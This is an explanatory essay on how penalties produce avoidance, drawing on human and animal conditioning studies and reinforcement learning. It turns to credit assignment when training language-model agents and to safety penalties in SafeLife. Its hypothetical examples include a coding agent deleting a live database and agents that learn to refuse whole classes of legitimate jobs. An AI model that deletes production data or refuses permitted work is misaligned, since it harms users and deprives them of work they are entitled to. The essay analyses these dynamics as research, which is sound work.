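Learning what a cue predicts is also different from learning which act produces the cue. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) separated the two with a computer game. The 135 participants could click on two planets, and each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After the players had practiced, the researchers added spaceships. A click on one planet now had a 20% chance of bringing a ship that took 20% of the player's points after six seconds on the screen. A click on the other planet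 was just as likely to bring a different ship, which did nothing. On half of the ships' appearances, players could raise a shield by giving up 50 points. The shield prevented any loss but also stopped them from earning points until the ship had gone.

Clicking the punished planet was a poor choice because the other planet earned the same points with no risk. Each click on the punished planet earned 50 points on average but carried a 20% chance of losing 20% of the player's total, an average loss of 4%. Without the shield, a player with more than about 1,250 points therefore lost more than they gained, on average.

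Even so, only 43 participants came to prefer the safe planet. The other 92 showed no clear preference and, as a group, made no significant gain after the attacks started. They disliked losing points as much as the successful players did. They also knew which ship attacked, rated it just as badly, and clicked less while it was on the screen. But they had not learned that their own clicks on one planet brought the ship. They used the shield about as often as the successful players but did not clearly reserve it for the dangerous ship.

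So most of these people connected the penalty with the ship but not with the click that made it appear. The design may have contributed to this, because the ship came between the click and the loss. In animal experiments, putting a tone between a response and its shock slows learning that the response causes the shock, because the tone predicts the shock better, according to the 2018 review by Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues.

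Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023) then tested whether an explanation would help, in three experiments with 404 people (*A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*). After three blocks of attacks, they told participants exactly which planet brought which ship. Participants had to answer questions about this correctly before continuing. The table shows how many people in each experiment learned to avoid the punished planet, and when.

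| What differed between groups | Avoided it before the explanation | Avoided it only afterward | Largely failed to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between click and ship (0, 1.5 or 3 seconds) | 34 | 92 | 41 |
| Chance that a click brought a ship (10%, 20% or 40%) | 37 | 60 | 46 |
| Rare severe losses or frequent mild ones | 33 | 39 | 22 |

The explanation helped most of those who had not worked it out, but about a quarter of all participants kept clicking the punished planet. Many of them continued to blame the wrong planet, although they had just passed the test. False beliefs probably don't fully account for their choices, because beliefs in this group had little relation to where people clicked.

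The delay made no measurable difference, but the frequency of punishment did. In the last experiment, some participants had a 10% chance per click of an attack that took 40% of their points, and others had a 40% chance of one that took 10%. Although the average loss per click was 4% in both groups, participants with frequent mild losses avoided the punished planet more.

### Avoidance of similar cues

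To measure how far avoidance spreads to similar cues, researchers plot a *generalization gradient*, which shows how a response changes as a cue becomes less like the original. The flatter the gradient, the more the learner treats different cues alike. In 1964, Honig and Slivka found that punished pigeons held back less as the cue became less like the punished one, although Doughty and colleagues judged that the cue itself was clearly responsible in only one of the three birds. Later attempts to find such gradients in people who lost points mostly failed, because participants held back only after a loss. They responded to the cue itself only when the loss was delayed and they had received instructions.

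Gradients are easier to find when people can cancel a shock. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* (Cameron, Schlund and Dymond, 2015) tested 54 people with circles of different sizes. For half of them, a shock always followed the largest circle and never the smallest, and for the rest this was reversed. The researchers then told some participants that a mouse click would cancel the shock and showed others a film of a man doing it, so nobody had to discover the response by trial and error. In a test without shocks, both groups also avoided the intermediate circles, in proportion to how much they resembled the dangerous one. People can also learn the fear itself without receiving a shock. In an earlier study by Olsson and Phelps, people who had only been told that a face would come with shocks reacted about as strongly as people who had received them.

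Clicking a mouse takes almost no effort, though, so it makes sense to click whenever a circle might mean a shock. An experiment by van Meurs and colleagues, which Cameron and colleagues describe, gave avoidance a drawback. Participants played a farmer choosing between two routes to a field. The short route always led to a successful harvest, but brought a shock if the dangerous circle was on the screen. The long route never brought a shock, but made a successful harvest less likely. People took the long route most often for the dangerous circle, and less often as the circles became less similar to it. So they risked their harvest even for circles that had never come with a shock. Whether this was a mistake depends on how well they could tell the circles apart, because the long route may be the better choice when a circle looks very similar to the dangerous one.

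### What an alternative reward changes

A punished act is easier to give up when there is another way to earn a reward. According to Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues, the suppression is also more stable. This resembles an old extension of two-factor theory, which held that punishment works only by training the animal to do something else. But Dunham (1971) examined the research on punishment and found no direct evidence that such alternative behavior develops, or that it causes the punished act to decline, so an alternative seems to be helpful but not required.

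Punishment also changes which of several rewarded options a subject prefers. In *Punishment and dynamic choice*, Fontes and colleagues (2025) gave subjects two options and kept changing which one was rewarded more. When both were punished equally often, subjects preferred the more rewarded option even more strongly. When one was punished more often, subjects shifted toward the other. A trainer who wants the learner to avoid only the punished act therefore has to consider which other options are rewarded. If leaving is the only unpunished alternative, punishment will favor leaving. The learner is more likely to avoid only the act if punishment follows that specific act often and predictably, and the same reward is available in the same place without punishment.

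In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014) tested sugar water as an alternative to a much stronger reward, cocaine. Their rats had to press a "seeking" lever to make a "taking" lever appear, and one press on the taking lever delivered cocaine. In half of the cycles, the researchers gave a shock for either seeking or taking. Some rats could also get sugar water by poking their noses into a tray. Without sugar, punishing taking reduced cocaine use less than punishing seeking. With sugar available, the two punishments worked equally well. In a second experiment, sugar also helped rats with a long history of cocaine use to stop seeking it, but some kept going despite the shocks and the sugar.

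The same experiment can show whether avoidance spread back to an earlier step, because the rats could reach the taking lever only through the seeking lever. When the researchers punished taking, the rats hesitated mainly at the taking lever rather than the seeking lever. Seeking was still worthwhile because half of the cycles ended in cocaine. Findley's monkeys similarly left the blue light on when it might lead to food.

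## How does a penalty change earlier decisions in reinforcement learning?

Whether a reinforcement-learning program learns to avoid an early step depends on what usually follows that step, as it did for the rats that kept seeking cocaine. A penalty at the end lowers the expected total reward, rewards along the way raise it, and the program's own mistakes also affect it. In small examples, this total can be calculated exactly.

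### How a penalty moves back along a chain

Suppose a program always passes through situation A and then situation B, after which it receives a penalty of −10 and the episode ends. It has no choices to make and only learns to predict. A standard method for this is *temporal-difference learning*, which keeps an estimate V of the value of each situation and corrects it after every step:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × (r + γ × V(s′) − V(s))

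Here s is the situation the program has just left, s′ is the next one, and r is the reward it received on the way. γ is the discount, and the learning rate α scales each correction. The part in the outer parentheses is the *prediction error*, which compares the old estimate for s with a better-informed one made after the reward and the next situation are known.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and all values start at 0. In the first episode, the move from A to B brings no reward and B's value is still 0, so A stays at 0. The penalty of −10 then lowers B to 0.5 × −10 = −5. In the second episode, B is already at −5 when the program moves there from A, so A falls to 0.5 × 0.9 × −5 = −2.25. The penalty then moves B halfway from −5 to −10, to −7.5.

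| After episode | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | −2.25 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −4.5 | −8.75 |
| 4 | −6.19 | −9.38 |
| Many | −9 | −10 |

The penalty moves back one situation per episode. In a chain of ten situations, the value of the first would not change until the tenth episode, and it would end up at about −3.9 because of the discount.

The values also lag when the penalty stops. If the trainer removes it after the second episode, B's value recovers to −3.75 in the third, but A's value falls from −2.25 to −4.5, because B's value was still −7.5 when the program left A. A's value starts to recover only in the fourth episode.

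Other methods wait until the episode ends and use the total reward that followed each situation. They would lower the estimate for A to −4.5 after the first episode. This is faster, but the estimate then depends heavily on how that one episode ended, which matters for language models.

### Where the method matches animals and where it fails

With B as the tone and A as the light, the same equation produces second-order conditioning. Before the light is introduced, the tone has been paired with many shocks and has a value of −10. No more shocks follow. The first pairing of light and tone changes the light's value to −4.5 and the tone's to −5. The light's value stays at −4.5 after the second pairing and then moves toward zero, because it depends on the tone's value, which is also moving toward zero. *A-learning* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2020) simulated the same procedure with a reward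 and a closely related model, and the response to the second-order cue also grew at first and later disappeared.

The method fits Rizley and Rescorla's finding that rats still feared the light after the researchers had extinguished their fear of the tone. A program stores separate values for the light and the tone, and it corrects the light's value only when the light appears again.

Temporal-difference learning does not account for sensory preconditioning, in which a light and a tone are presented together before either has been paired with a reward. Both values are 0 and there is no reward, so the prediction error is 0 and the program learns nothing, whereas rats do learn. Prével and Krebs (2021), in *Higher-Order Conditioning With Simultaneous and Backward Conditioned Stimulus*, describe a less familiar problem. In experiments by Barnet and colleagues in the 1990s, cue 1 came at the same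 time as the outcome or after it. Cue 1 evoked little response, and when it came after the outcome, it signaled that the outcome was not coming. But when the researchers then presented cue 2 before cue 1, cue 2 evoked a substantial response. Temporal-difference learning can't explain this response because cue 2 can only take on the value of cue 1, which was low or had the wrong sign.

Prével and Krebs think the subjects had learned the order and timing of events and used this to work out that the outcome was due. *Model-based* reinforcement learning programs do something similar. In the simplest version, the value of cue 2 is the value of cue 1 multiplied by the probability that cue 1 comes next. That would explain sensory preconditioning but not Barnet's results, which would require the subjects to predict the outcome itself from cue 2.

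There are other mismatches:

- Temporal-difference learning carries a penalty back through any number of cues. O’Reilly, Frank and colleagues (2007), in *PVLV*, could find only two publications on third-order conditioning in animals, and these suggest that it is weak or absent.
- Animals learn about as well when the delay between cue and outcome varies as when it is fixed. O'Reilly and colleagues argue that this is hard to explain if value has to travel back along an unbroken chain of moments.
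- In the table of values above, A can return to 0 but can never become positive. Rats can come to treat cue 2 as a safety signal after long training.

The evidence from the brain is similarly mixed. In the mid-1990s, researchers found that the activity of most dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques closely resembled a prediction error. The neurons fired more for an unexpected reward, less when an expected reward didn't arrive, and at their usual rate when a fully expected reward arrived. But in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) conclude that the match holds mainly in tasks simple enough for temporal-difference learning to solve. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports that dopamine signals in rats also reflect how predictable a neutral cue is, even before any cue has value.

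All of this limits what temporal-difference learning can explain about rats, but the arithmetic still holds for programs, because programmers wrote the update rule into them.

### Choosing the least bad action

So far the program has only predicted the penalty. To avoid it, the program must also choose between responses. The model in *A-learning* estimates a value for each response to each cue and uses a rule called *softmax* to pick higher-valued responses more often. The probability of a response is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its value, where β sets how strongly the model favors the highest-valued response.

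In one simulation by Ghirlanda and colleagues, a warning cue lasted two time steps and was followed by an outcome worth −10. One of five responses ended the trial and canceled the outcome, and the other four did nothing. The model soon chose the canceling response nearly every time. That response never earned anything, so its value stayed near 0, while the values of the others fell. If β is 1, the canceling response is worth 0, and the other four are worth −4, the model chooses the canceling response with a probability of about 93%, up from 20% at the start.

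This account of avoidance is simpler than Mowrer's two-factor theory because it requires neither fear nor relief. Like real animals, the model also had more trouble learning a response that cancelled the outcome but left the warning cue on, because the cue itself had become bad. An exit that brings no reward can therefore become the usual response if every alternative has gone badly, even if one of them could have gone well with more practice.

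### Cliff walking: when a learner's own slips count against it

In a standard textbook exercise called cliff walking, a program moves across a grid from a start to a goal, with a cliff along the direct line between them. The program loses 1 point for every step. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge. To keep exploring, the program moves in a random direction 10% of the time, so beside the cliff it steps off by accident on about 2.5% of its moves.

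Two common methods learn different routes here. Both estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and both correct it with a prediction error. They differ only in how they value the next situation, s′:

- *Sarsa* uses r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where a′ is the action that the program actually takes next, including any random slip.
- *Q-learning* uses r + γ × (the highest Q available in s′) − Q(s, a), whatever the program does next.

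Suppose the program is about to move to a square beside the cliff. From there the best move is worth −12, and stepping off is worth −113, which accounts for the fall and a new trip from the start. Q-learning always values the square at −12. Sarsa usually uses −12 too, but on 2.5% of visits it uses −113, so its average is about −14.5 (ignoring slips in other directions). Sarsa lowers the value of every square along the edge by a similar amount. Moving one row further away adds only two steps to the trip, one up and one down.

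So Sarsa learns to take a detour, and Q-learning learns the route along the edge. The edge route is better for a program that never moves at random, but while Q-learning is still exploring, its random moves sometimes make it fall, and it does worse than Sarsa. If the random moves gradually stop, both methods end up with the shortest route.

Sarsa's detour is an example of backward spread. The penalty is for stepping off the cliff, but the program learns to avoid the squares from which it might step off. This is reasonable, because the edge is a bad place for a program that makes a random move one time in ten. The avoidance results from this randomness as much as from the cliff, so it should disappear as the random moves are phased out.

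### The room: learning to stay out or learning to be careful

In an even smaller example of the same conflict, a learner can enter a room or walk away. Walking away earns 0. Inside the room, a careful act earns +1 and a careless one earns −10. If the learner is careless 20% of the time, entering earns an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so the learner does better by walking away. Entering is the better choice only if the learner is careless less than 1 time in 11, or about 9% of the time.

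This threshold depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a careless act is 100 instead, entering is better than staying out only when the learner is careless less than 1 time in 101. A trainer who raises the penalty to encourage care therefore also makes the room worth avoiding for learners that are already quite careful.

Sarsa would value the room at −1.2 if the learner kept slipping 20% of the time. Q-learning would value it at +1, the value of the careful act, so the learner would enter. A policy gradient is based on the learner's actual behavior, so in this respect it is closer to Sarsa.

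Let p be the probability of entering and c the probability of being careful inside. The average reward is then p × (11c − 10). Suppose the learner has one adjustable score for entering and another for care, and a logistic function turns each score into a probability between 0 and 1. The policy gradient changes each score in proportion to a slope, which is how fast the average reward rises as that score increases:

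- slope on entering = p × (1 − p) × (11c − 10)
- slope on care = 11 × p × c × (1 − c)

The table gives both slopes for a learner that enters half the time.

| Careless acts | Value of the room | Slope on entering | Slope on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 20% | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0.88 |
| 50% | −4.5 | −1.1 | 1.4 |
| 90% | −8.9 | −2.2 | 0.5 |

A learner that is careless 20% of the time becomes careful almost three times as fast as it becomes reluctant to enter. The two rates are equal at about 58% careless, and at 90% the learner becomes reluctant more than four times as fast as it becomes careful. A learner that usually fails is slow to become careful because it rarely performs the careful act and so has little success to build on. It quickly becomes reluctant to enter because nearly every visit ends badly.

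These slopes change as the learner changes. With very small learning steps, a learner that starts out careless 20% of the time enters less and less often until its carelessness falls to the threshold of 1 in 11. At that point it still enters about 46% of the time, and the rate then rises again because entering has become worthwhile. A learner that starts out careless 90% of the time is entering only about once in 20,000 opportunities when it reaches the same threshold. It will eventually recover too, but only after an enormous number of opportunities, because it can practice care only inside the room.

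Both learners faced the same penalty, and for both the best long-run policy is to enter and be careful. They differed in how skilled they were at the start, so it is hard to say in general whether penalties cause avoidance. The room example suggests that they do so mostly in tasks where the learner usually fails and can opt out with little loss of reward. But the example is a toy with two adjustable numbers, whereas a language model has billions, shared across all its tasks. Either carefulness or avoidance learned in one task could therefore carry over to others.

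### One score for a whole answer

The room has only two decisions, so there is little doubt about which decisions led to the penalty, but a language model's answer can contain thousands. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys credit-assignment methods for language models, which differ in how they spread a score over these decisions.

The simplest methods give every token of an answer the same credit, as in the setup Zhu and colleagues describe. One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's *advantage*.

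For example, the coding agent might attempt one database job four times. In two attempts it opens the configuration file and deletes the database, for a reward of −1 each. In the third it opens the file and finishes the job, for +1, and in the fourth it refuses, for 0. Subtracting the average reward of −0.25 gives advantages of −0.75, −0.75, +1.25 and +0.25. The advantages of the three attempts that opened the file add up to −0.25, so training makes opening the file a little less likely and refusing a little more likely. If two of those three attempts had finished the job and only one had deleted the database, their advantages would add up to +0.25 and the refusal's would be −0.25, so the effect would reverse.

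If all four attempts open the file at the same point and in the same way, their advantages add up to 0, so the pushes cancel out in this simple form of the method. The agent can learn to avoid a step only if some of its attempts skip it.

A step that makes no difference to the result gets pushed up about as often as down over enough attempts, but this can take a very large number of them. Suppose the agent has reached a live database in eight attempts. Six ended well, scoring 1, and two ended badly, scoring 0. Only one of the eight began by opening the configuration file, and it ended badly. A method that uses only final scores gives opening the file a value of 0. Temporal-difference learning, if it goes over the same eight attempts repeatedly without discounting, gives it a value of 0.75, because opening the file led to the database, and the attempts that reached the database scored 0.75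 on average.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO, brings this advantage to language models. It trains a separate value function to estimate the expected score at each token and calculates credit from temporal-difference errors. If the estimate is 0.4 both before and after the agent opens the file, opening it gets no blame. If the agent then deletes the database and scores −1, the deletion gets an error of −1.4. PPO usually blends errors from several later steps, so in practice some of the blame still reaches earlier actions. Zhang notes that an accurate value function is notoriously hard to train for a language model, which is one reason developers turned to methods without one.

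Even with a perfect value function, the learner in the room example would learn to avoid the room. If it enters half the time and is careless 20% of the time, its expected return before it decides is −0.6. Entering lowers this to −1.2, an error of −0.6, and walking away raises it to 0, an error of +0.6. Better credit assignment avoids discouraging steps that only happened to come before a failure, but it still discourages a step that leads to failure because the learner isn't yet good at what comes next.

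Chance matters more as attempts get longer. Zhang estimates that a single answer takes roughly 500 tokens for easy mathematics and more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. An agent's attempt commonly takes 10 to 100 turns, and agents in one set-up for fixing real software bugs averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If one bad tool call on the third turn makes such an attempt fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. By Zhang's rough estimate, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times lower in a 100-turn attempt than in a single answer.

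Some evidence suggests that this noise does harm. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained with one score per attempt began repeating themselves, which they called the "echo trap". Although repetition differs from avoidance, here too the agents learned unintended behavior from a crude score.

Researchers have proposed many finer-grained ways to assign credit. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes GiGPO, which finds situations that recur across attempts and compares what the agent did next in each. For the coding agent, it could compare all the attempts that had just found the password, so the penalty would apply to connecting to the live database rather than to opening the file. But it doesn't distinguish the agent's reasoning from its actions within a step. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes a method that instead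 assigns credit using the structure of the agent's shell commands.

Zhang proves that if the text leaves out something that affects the result, the text and the scores may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. For instance, the same password might open a scratch database on some days and the live one on others. If nothing in the text shows which one is open, the agent can't learn to delete only scratch databases. It can learn to delete whichever database it opens, to delete neither, or to check first, provided that some of its attempts include checking.

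### Why agents have more to avoid than chatbots

In *single-turn* training, the trainer picks a prompt, the model writes one answer, and the answer gets a score. Training changes the probabilities only of tokens that the model writes, which don't include the prompt. The trainer can keep asking questions about databases however badly the model does on them, so a penalty can't teach the model to avoid being asked.

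This rules out learning to avoid the prompt, but a penalty at the end of a long answer can still discourage decisions made early in that answer, such as trying a risky method of proof. The model may also be able to avoid the penalty by refusing, saying that it doesn't know, or writing something too vague to be wrong. Whether it learns to do so depends on how the trainer scores those answers.

If no exit scores better than a failure, the learner can improve its score only by taking more care. This was the case in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where a refusal would have counted as a wrong answer. In the room example, preventing the learner from leaving when it is careless 90% of the time raises the slope on care from 0.5 to about 1, because every attempt now gives it practice.

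An agent's actions help determine what it sees next. It can choose whether to open a file or call a tool, and sometimes which task to pick from a list. Each choice consists of tokens that the model wrote, so each gets a share of the credit or blame for the outcome. An agent can therefore learn to avoid a situation as well as to behave differently in it. This possibility follows from how the training works, but experiments are needed to show whether it happens to any great extent.

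Even in theory, a penalty can teach an agent to avoid an earlier situation only if training offers an alternative, some attempts take it, and those attempts score better. An agent assigned only to clean up a database will usually score badly if it never connects to one, which discourages avoidance. If the trainer always assigns the jobs, no penalty can directly teach the agent to prefer page layout to databases. The agent might still pick page layout later, when a user lets it choose. That preference must have another source, perhaps reluctance learned during database jobs that carried over to the choice between jobs.

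## What happens to exploration after a situation has been penalized?

A learner that chooses where to go also determines which of its mistakes it will discover. If it overrates a situation, it goes back, gets worse results than it predicted and lowers its estimate. But it stays away from a situation it underrates, so it gets no results that would raise its estimate. The clumsy learner in the room example eventually recovered only because it still entered the room very rarely.

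Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either. They argued that repeating what has worked is enough to make people and organizations seem afraid of risk or unwilling to change, even if they are neither.

### How the hot stove effect works

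The argument has three assumptions: results vary by chance, the learner finds out only about the options it chooses, and it returns more often to options that have gone well. Suppose an option gives a reward of +3 or −1 with equal probability, an average of +1 per try. Doing nothing gives 0. The learner keeps trying the option until its average result falls below zero, then quits for good. Half of all learners get −1 on the first try and quit immediately. A few more quit later, so about 54% end up avoiding an option that is better on average than doing nothing.

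If the payoffs are instead +1 or −3, half of all learners win on the first try and overrate the option. But they keep playing, and all of them eventually quit. Learners who are too optimistic about the bad option therefore all correct their mistake over time, while those who gave up on the good option never do because they have stopped trying it.

Even partial avoidance can bias a learner's estimates downward. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes a learner that samples an option twice, where payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average above 0, the learner takes ten more samples. Otherwise, it takes only one more. Its final estimate is the average of all its samples. Over many learners, these estimates average −0.14 instead of 0, and about 59% are negative.

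The bias arises because a learner who starts badly takes fewer further samples, so the early payoffs count for more in the final estimate. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more samples will on average pull the estimate down to 0.17. If they average −1, the single extra sample will on average pull it up only to −0.67. Denrell proves that the bias appears with any distribution of payoffs, as long as better early results lead to more sampling. It grows when payoffs are more variable and disappears if the learner keeps sampling for long enough. In a version with normally distributed payoffs, even ideal Bayesian learners, whose beliefs are right on average, mostly rate their option below what such options are typically worth.

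The same thing happens to simple reinforcement-learning programs. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, simulated a program choosing between a safe option that always pays 1 and a risky one that pays 1.5 on average. The program has a learning rate α and chooses by softmax, favoring the higher-valued option more as β rises. Denrell showed in 2007 that such a program ends up preferring the worse, safe option if α × (β + 1) is greater than 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, this happens when β is above 3. A high learning rate means that one bad result greatly lowers the program's estimate of the risky option, and a high β then makes the program less likely to try it again.

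This suggests that learning more slowly or choosing less consistently could reduce the problem. Denrell and March found that both help, but that both have drawbacks. Slower learning makes a learner slow to give up on bad options as well as good ones.

The evidence from people is mixed. Denrell considers the experimental support good. But Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, ran two experiments in which the payoffs changed over time, and their typical participant did not become risk averse. People were more likely to choose the risky option just after losing on it than just after a safe choice, so a single loss didn't usually make them avoid it. Working in a group also seems to reduce avoidance. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier gave an online task to 185 people working alone and 400 in groups of two to eight, and those in groups were less prone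 to avoid risks worth taking, apparently because others' choices led them to sample the risky option again.

*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes a similar trap for people who attend to only some features of what they avoid. Avoidance that has spread from one situation to others like it could become permanent in this way. For example, a coding agent that turns down every job mentioning a database will never learn that jobs with the words "read-only copy" are harmless.

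### Avoidance that protects fear from extinction

Fear can last for the same reason. In a 2009 experiment by the psychologist Peter Lovibond and colleagues, people learned to fear a cue that came with shocks and to press a button that would cancel the shock. The researchers then stopped the shocks but let some participants keep using the button. When the researchers later took the button away, these participants still expected a shock, while those who had gone without it had lost much of their fear. The participants who pressed the button had seen the cue many times without a shock, but they could credit the button for that. Psychologists call this effect *protection from extinction*.

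Whether people avoid a feared cue depends on what else they have to do. Binder and Spoormaker (2020), in *Quantifying Human Avoidance Behavior in Immersive Virtual Reality*, taught people that balloons of one color came with shocks. Participants then had to walk up to a balloon and touch it, choose between two paths that each passed a balloon, or search for fish in a pool with a balloon at either end. In the second experiment, with 72 people, the earlier shocks alone led to avoidance only in the pool, where participants could go wherever they liked. In the other two tasks, avoidance appeared only after further shocks. So a mild aversion may show up mainly where the cue is easy to avoid, and the person is also least likely to get over the aversion there.

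### Methods that penalize the approach to danger

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) used backward spread on purpose to address a problem that looks like the reverse of the hot stove effect, in which agents forget what they have learned to avoid. A program that stores its values in a table keeps a low value for a situation until it returns there. A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, estimates values with a neural network instead, and any update can change its estimates for situations it hasn't visited lately. Once a DQN reliably avoids a catastrophe, catastrophes drop out of its recent experience, the network forgets them, and the agent drifts back toward them. Staying away from a situation can therefore preserve an aversion or erase it, depending on how the learner stores its values.

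The remedy, *intrinsic fear*, is a second network that estimates F, the probability that a situation will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the program files the last few situations before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It trains the second network on equal numbers of both. When the DQN updates the value of an action, it moves toward this target:

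r + (the highest Q available in s′) − λ × F(s′)

Everything before the minus sign is ordinary Q-learning. The last term penalizes getting close to a catastrophe, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In one toy game, an agent earns more the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it walks off the edge. Ordinary DQNs kept dying occasionally, while every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, intrinsic fear led to higher scores and fewer lost lives. In Seaquest, scores rose but the agents died about as often as before. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, but the one with intrinsic fear learned to cross. Penalizing the approach to danger can evidently speed up learning as well as slow it.

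The danger zone has to start early enough for the agent to still prevent the failure. In some runs of a task where agents balanced a pole on a cart, the warning came only in the last five steps, when the pole was already certain to fall. Lipton and colleagues used a danger zone of 20 steps for that task.

Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward the agent can lose because of the fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, the agent's average reward falls by at most λ × ε. In the Atari games λ was 0.5, so the limit is 0.01 when ε is 2%. In the hill game λ was 40, so the limit reaches 1, the entire reward, when ε is only 2.5%. The guarantee is therefore reassuring only if the best policy rarely goes near danger. Their example of a risky job is a robot barber rewarded for a closer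 shave. A good barber is close to an accident all day, and an agent that maintains production databases is in much the same position.

Intrinsic fear also resists extinction by design. If a trainer removed the cliff, half of the second network's training examples would still come from old falls.

*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper by Mehdi Fatemi and colleagues, defines danger more narrowly. It focuses on *dead ends*, situations from which every course of action ends badly. A separate value function, trained with a reward of −1 for a bad ending and 0 otherwise, estimates how likely an action is to end badly even if the agent does its best afterward. While exploring, the agent may choose an action with a probability no greater than the estimated chance of avoiding a bad ending after taking it. If an action is 90% certain to lead to a dead end, the agent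 takes it at most 10% of the time. This helped agents cross a long, narrow bridge in a grid world, where agents that explored at random nearly always fell off before reaching the other side.

A square beside a cliff is not a dead end, because the program can step away from it, but intrinsic fear would penalize that square if falls often followed soon after. Fatemi's cap also applies only to exploration, so in principle it doesn't reduce the reward the program earns once it has learned. However, if the program wrongly estimates that a good action is hopeless, it will rarely try that action and so will rarely discover the mistake.

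Both methods predate the training of language models as agents. Researchers are still pursuing the idea in smaller programs. For example, *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) treats fear as a useful internal signal and borrows from research on how the brain recalls and inhibits fear.

### Larger penalties in SafeLife

Unlike these methods, raising the penalty alone doesn't show the agent where the danger is, and agents in SafeLife didn't work it out on their own. SafeLife is a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules. The trainer gives the agent a job and penalizes it for disturbing patterns unrelated to that job. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports the results of training agents with penalties of many sizes.

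- When the job was to create patterns, agents could earn a fairly high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. On a score that combined the two, every agent did worse than one that never moved.
- When the job was to remove patterns, the size of the penalty made little difference up to about 0.35. Beyond that, the agents' performance collapsed, and soon afterwards their side effects fell to nearly zero because they had stopped doing the job. No setting in between gave good results on both.
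- When the job was to reach an exit, agents could cross a region of fragile green patterns or one of robust yellow patterns that soon repaired themselves. Larger penalties reduced the damage, though it remained substantial. At no setting did the agents reliably go through the yellow region and avoid the green one.

The sudden collapse in the removal task fits the room example, in which a large enough penalty makes staying out the best policy for a learner too unskilled to be careful. The navigation result is more worrying because a safe route existed and the agents had a reason to learn it. Weights & Biases calls teaching agents this distinction an open problem.

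### Where the probability goes in a language model

A language model explores by sampling different answers. If the trainer chooses the prompts, the model can't avoid a question, but it can stop sampling a certain kind of answer, which then can't earn a reward.

An answer can become rare even if its reward is positive. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* gives the example of a model that earns 1 for writing "wedding" and 0.5 for writing "party". If it tries "wedding" first, its estimate of the expected reward rises to 1, and "party" then scores below that estimate. After four tries, two of each, the probability of "wedding" has risen from 50% to 88%. The post attributes this to the way PPO compares each reward with the current estimate, which in effect penalizes exploration. A commenter replied that the estimate keeps swinging only because the learning rate stays constant,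 and that the actual cause is too little exploration, a familiar problem with many known remedies. Under either explanation, the model stops trying answers before it has an accurate estimate of their rewards.

When training lowers the probability of one answer, the combined probability of the others must rise, because the probabilities add up to 100%. Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that almost all of the gain can go to whichever answer was already the most likely, which they call the *squeezing effect*.

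Suppose a model has four possible replies to a request to clean up a database, one of which is deletion, and the trainer penalizes deletion once. The update lowers the model's internal score for deletion and raises each other reply's score in proportion to that reply's probability. The table shows the result of one large training step, with each reply treated as a single token.

| Reply | Before, if deletion is rare | After | Before, if deletion is common | After |
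|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 60% | 71% | 5% | 6% |
| Make a backup, then clean up | 25% | 21% | 25% | 36% |
| Ask the user | 10% | 7% | 10% | 12% |
| Delete everything | 5% | 1% | 60% | 45% |

If deletion is common, penalizing it makes every alternative more likely, and making a backup gains the most probability. If deletion is rare, penalizing it makes both careful replies less likely, even though nobody penalized them, and about two-thirds of the probability that refusal gains comes from them. This loss is greatest when the penalized reply was already unlikely and one other reply is much more likely than the rest.

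Ren and Sutherland tested this with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. In the common "off-policy" form, people or other models wrote the answers beforehand, so the model being trained may assign both a low probability. The researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 such pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of answers. Nearly all the answers became less likely, including the preferred ones. The probability shifted to the tokens that were already most likely. Their total log-probability rose from −113 to −63, a larger increase than ordinary fine-tuning produced for the answers it trained on. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why models sometimes repeat themselves after DPO.

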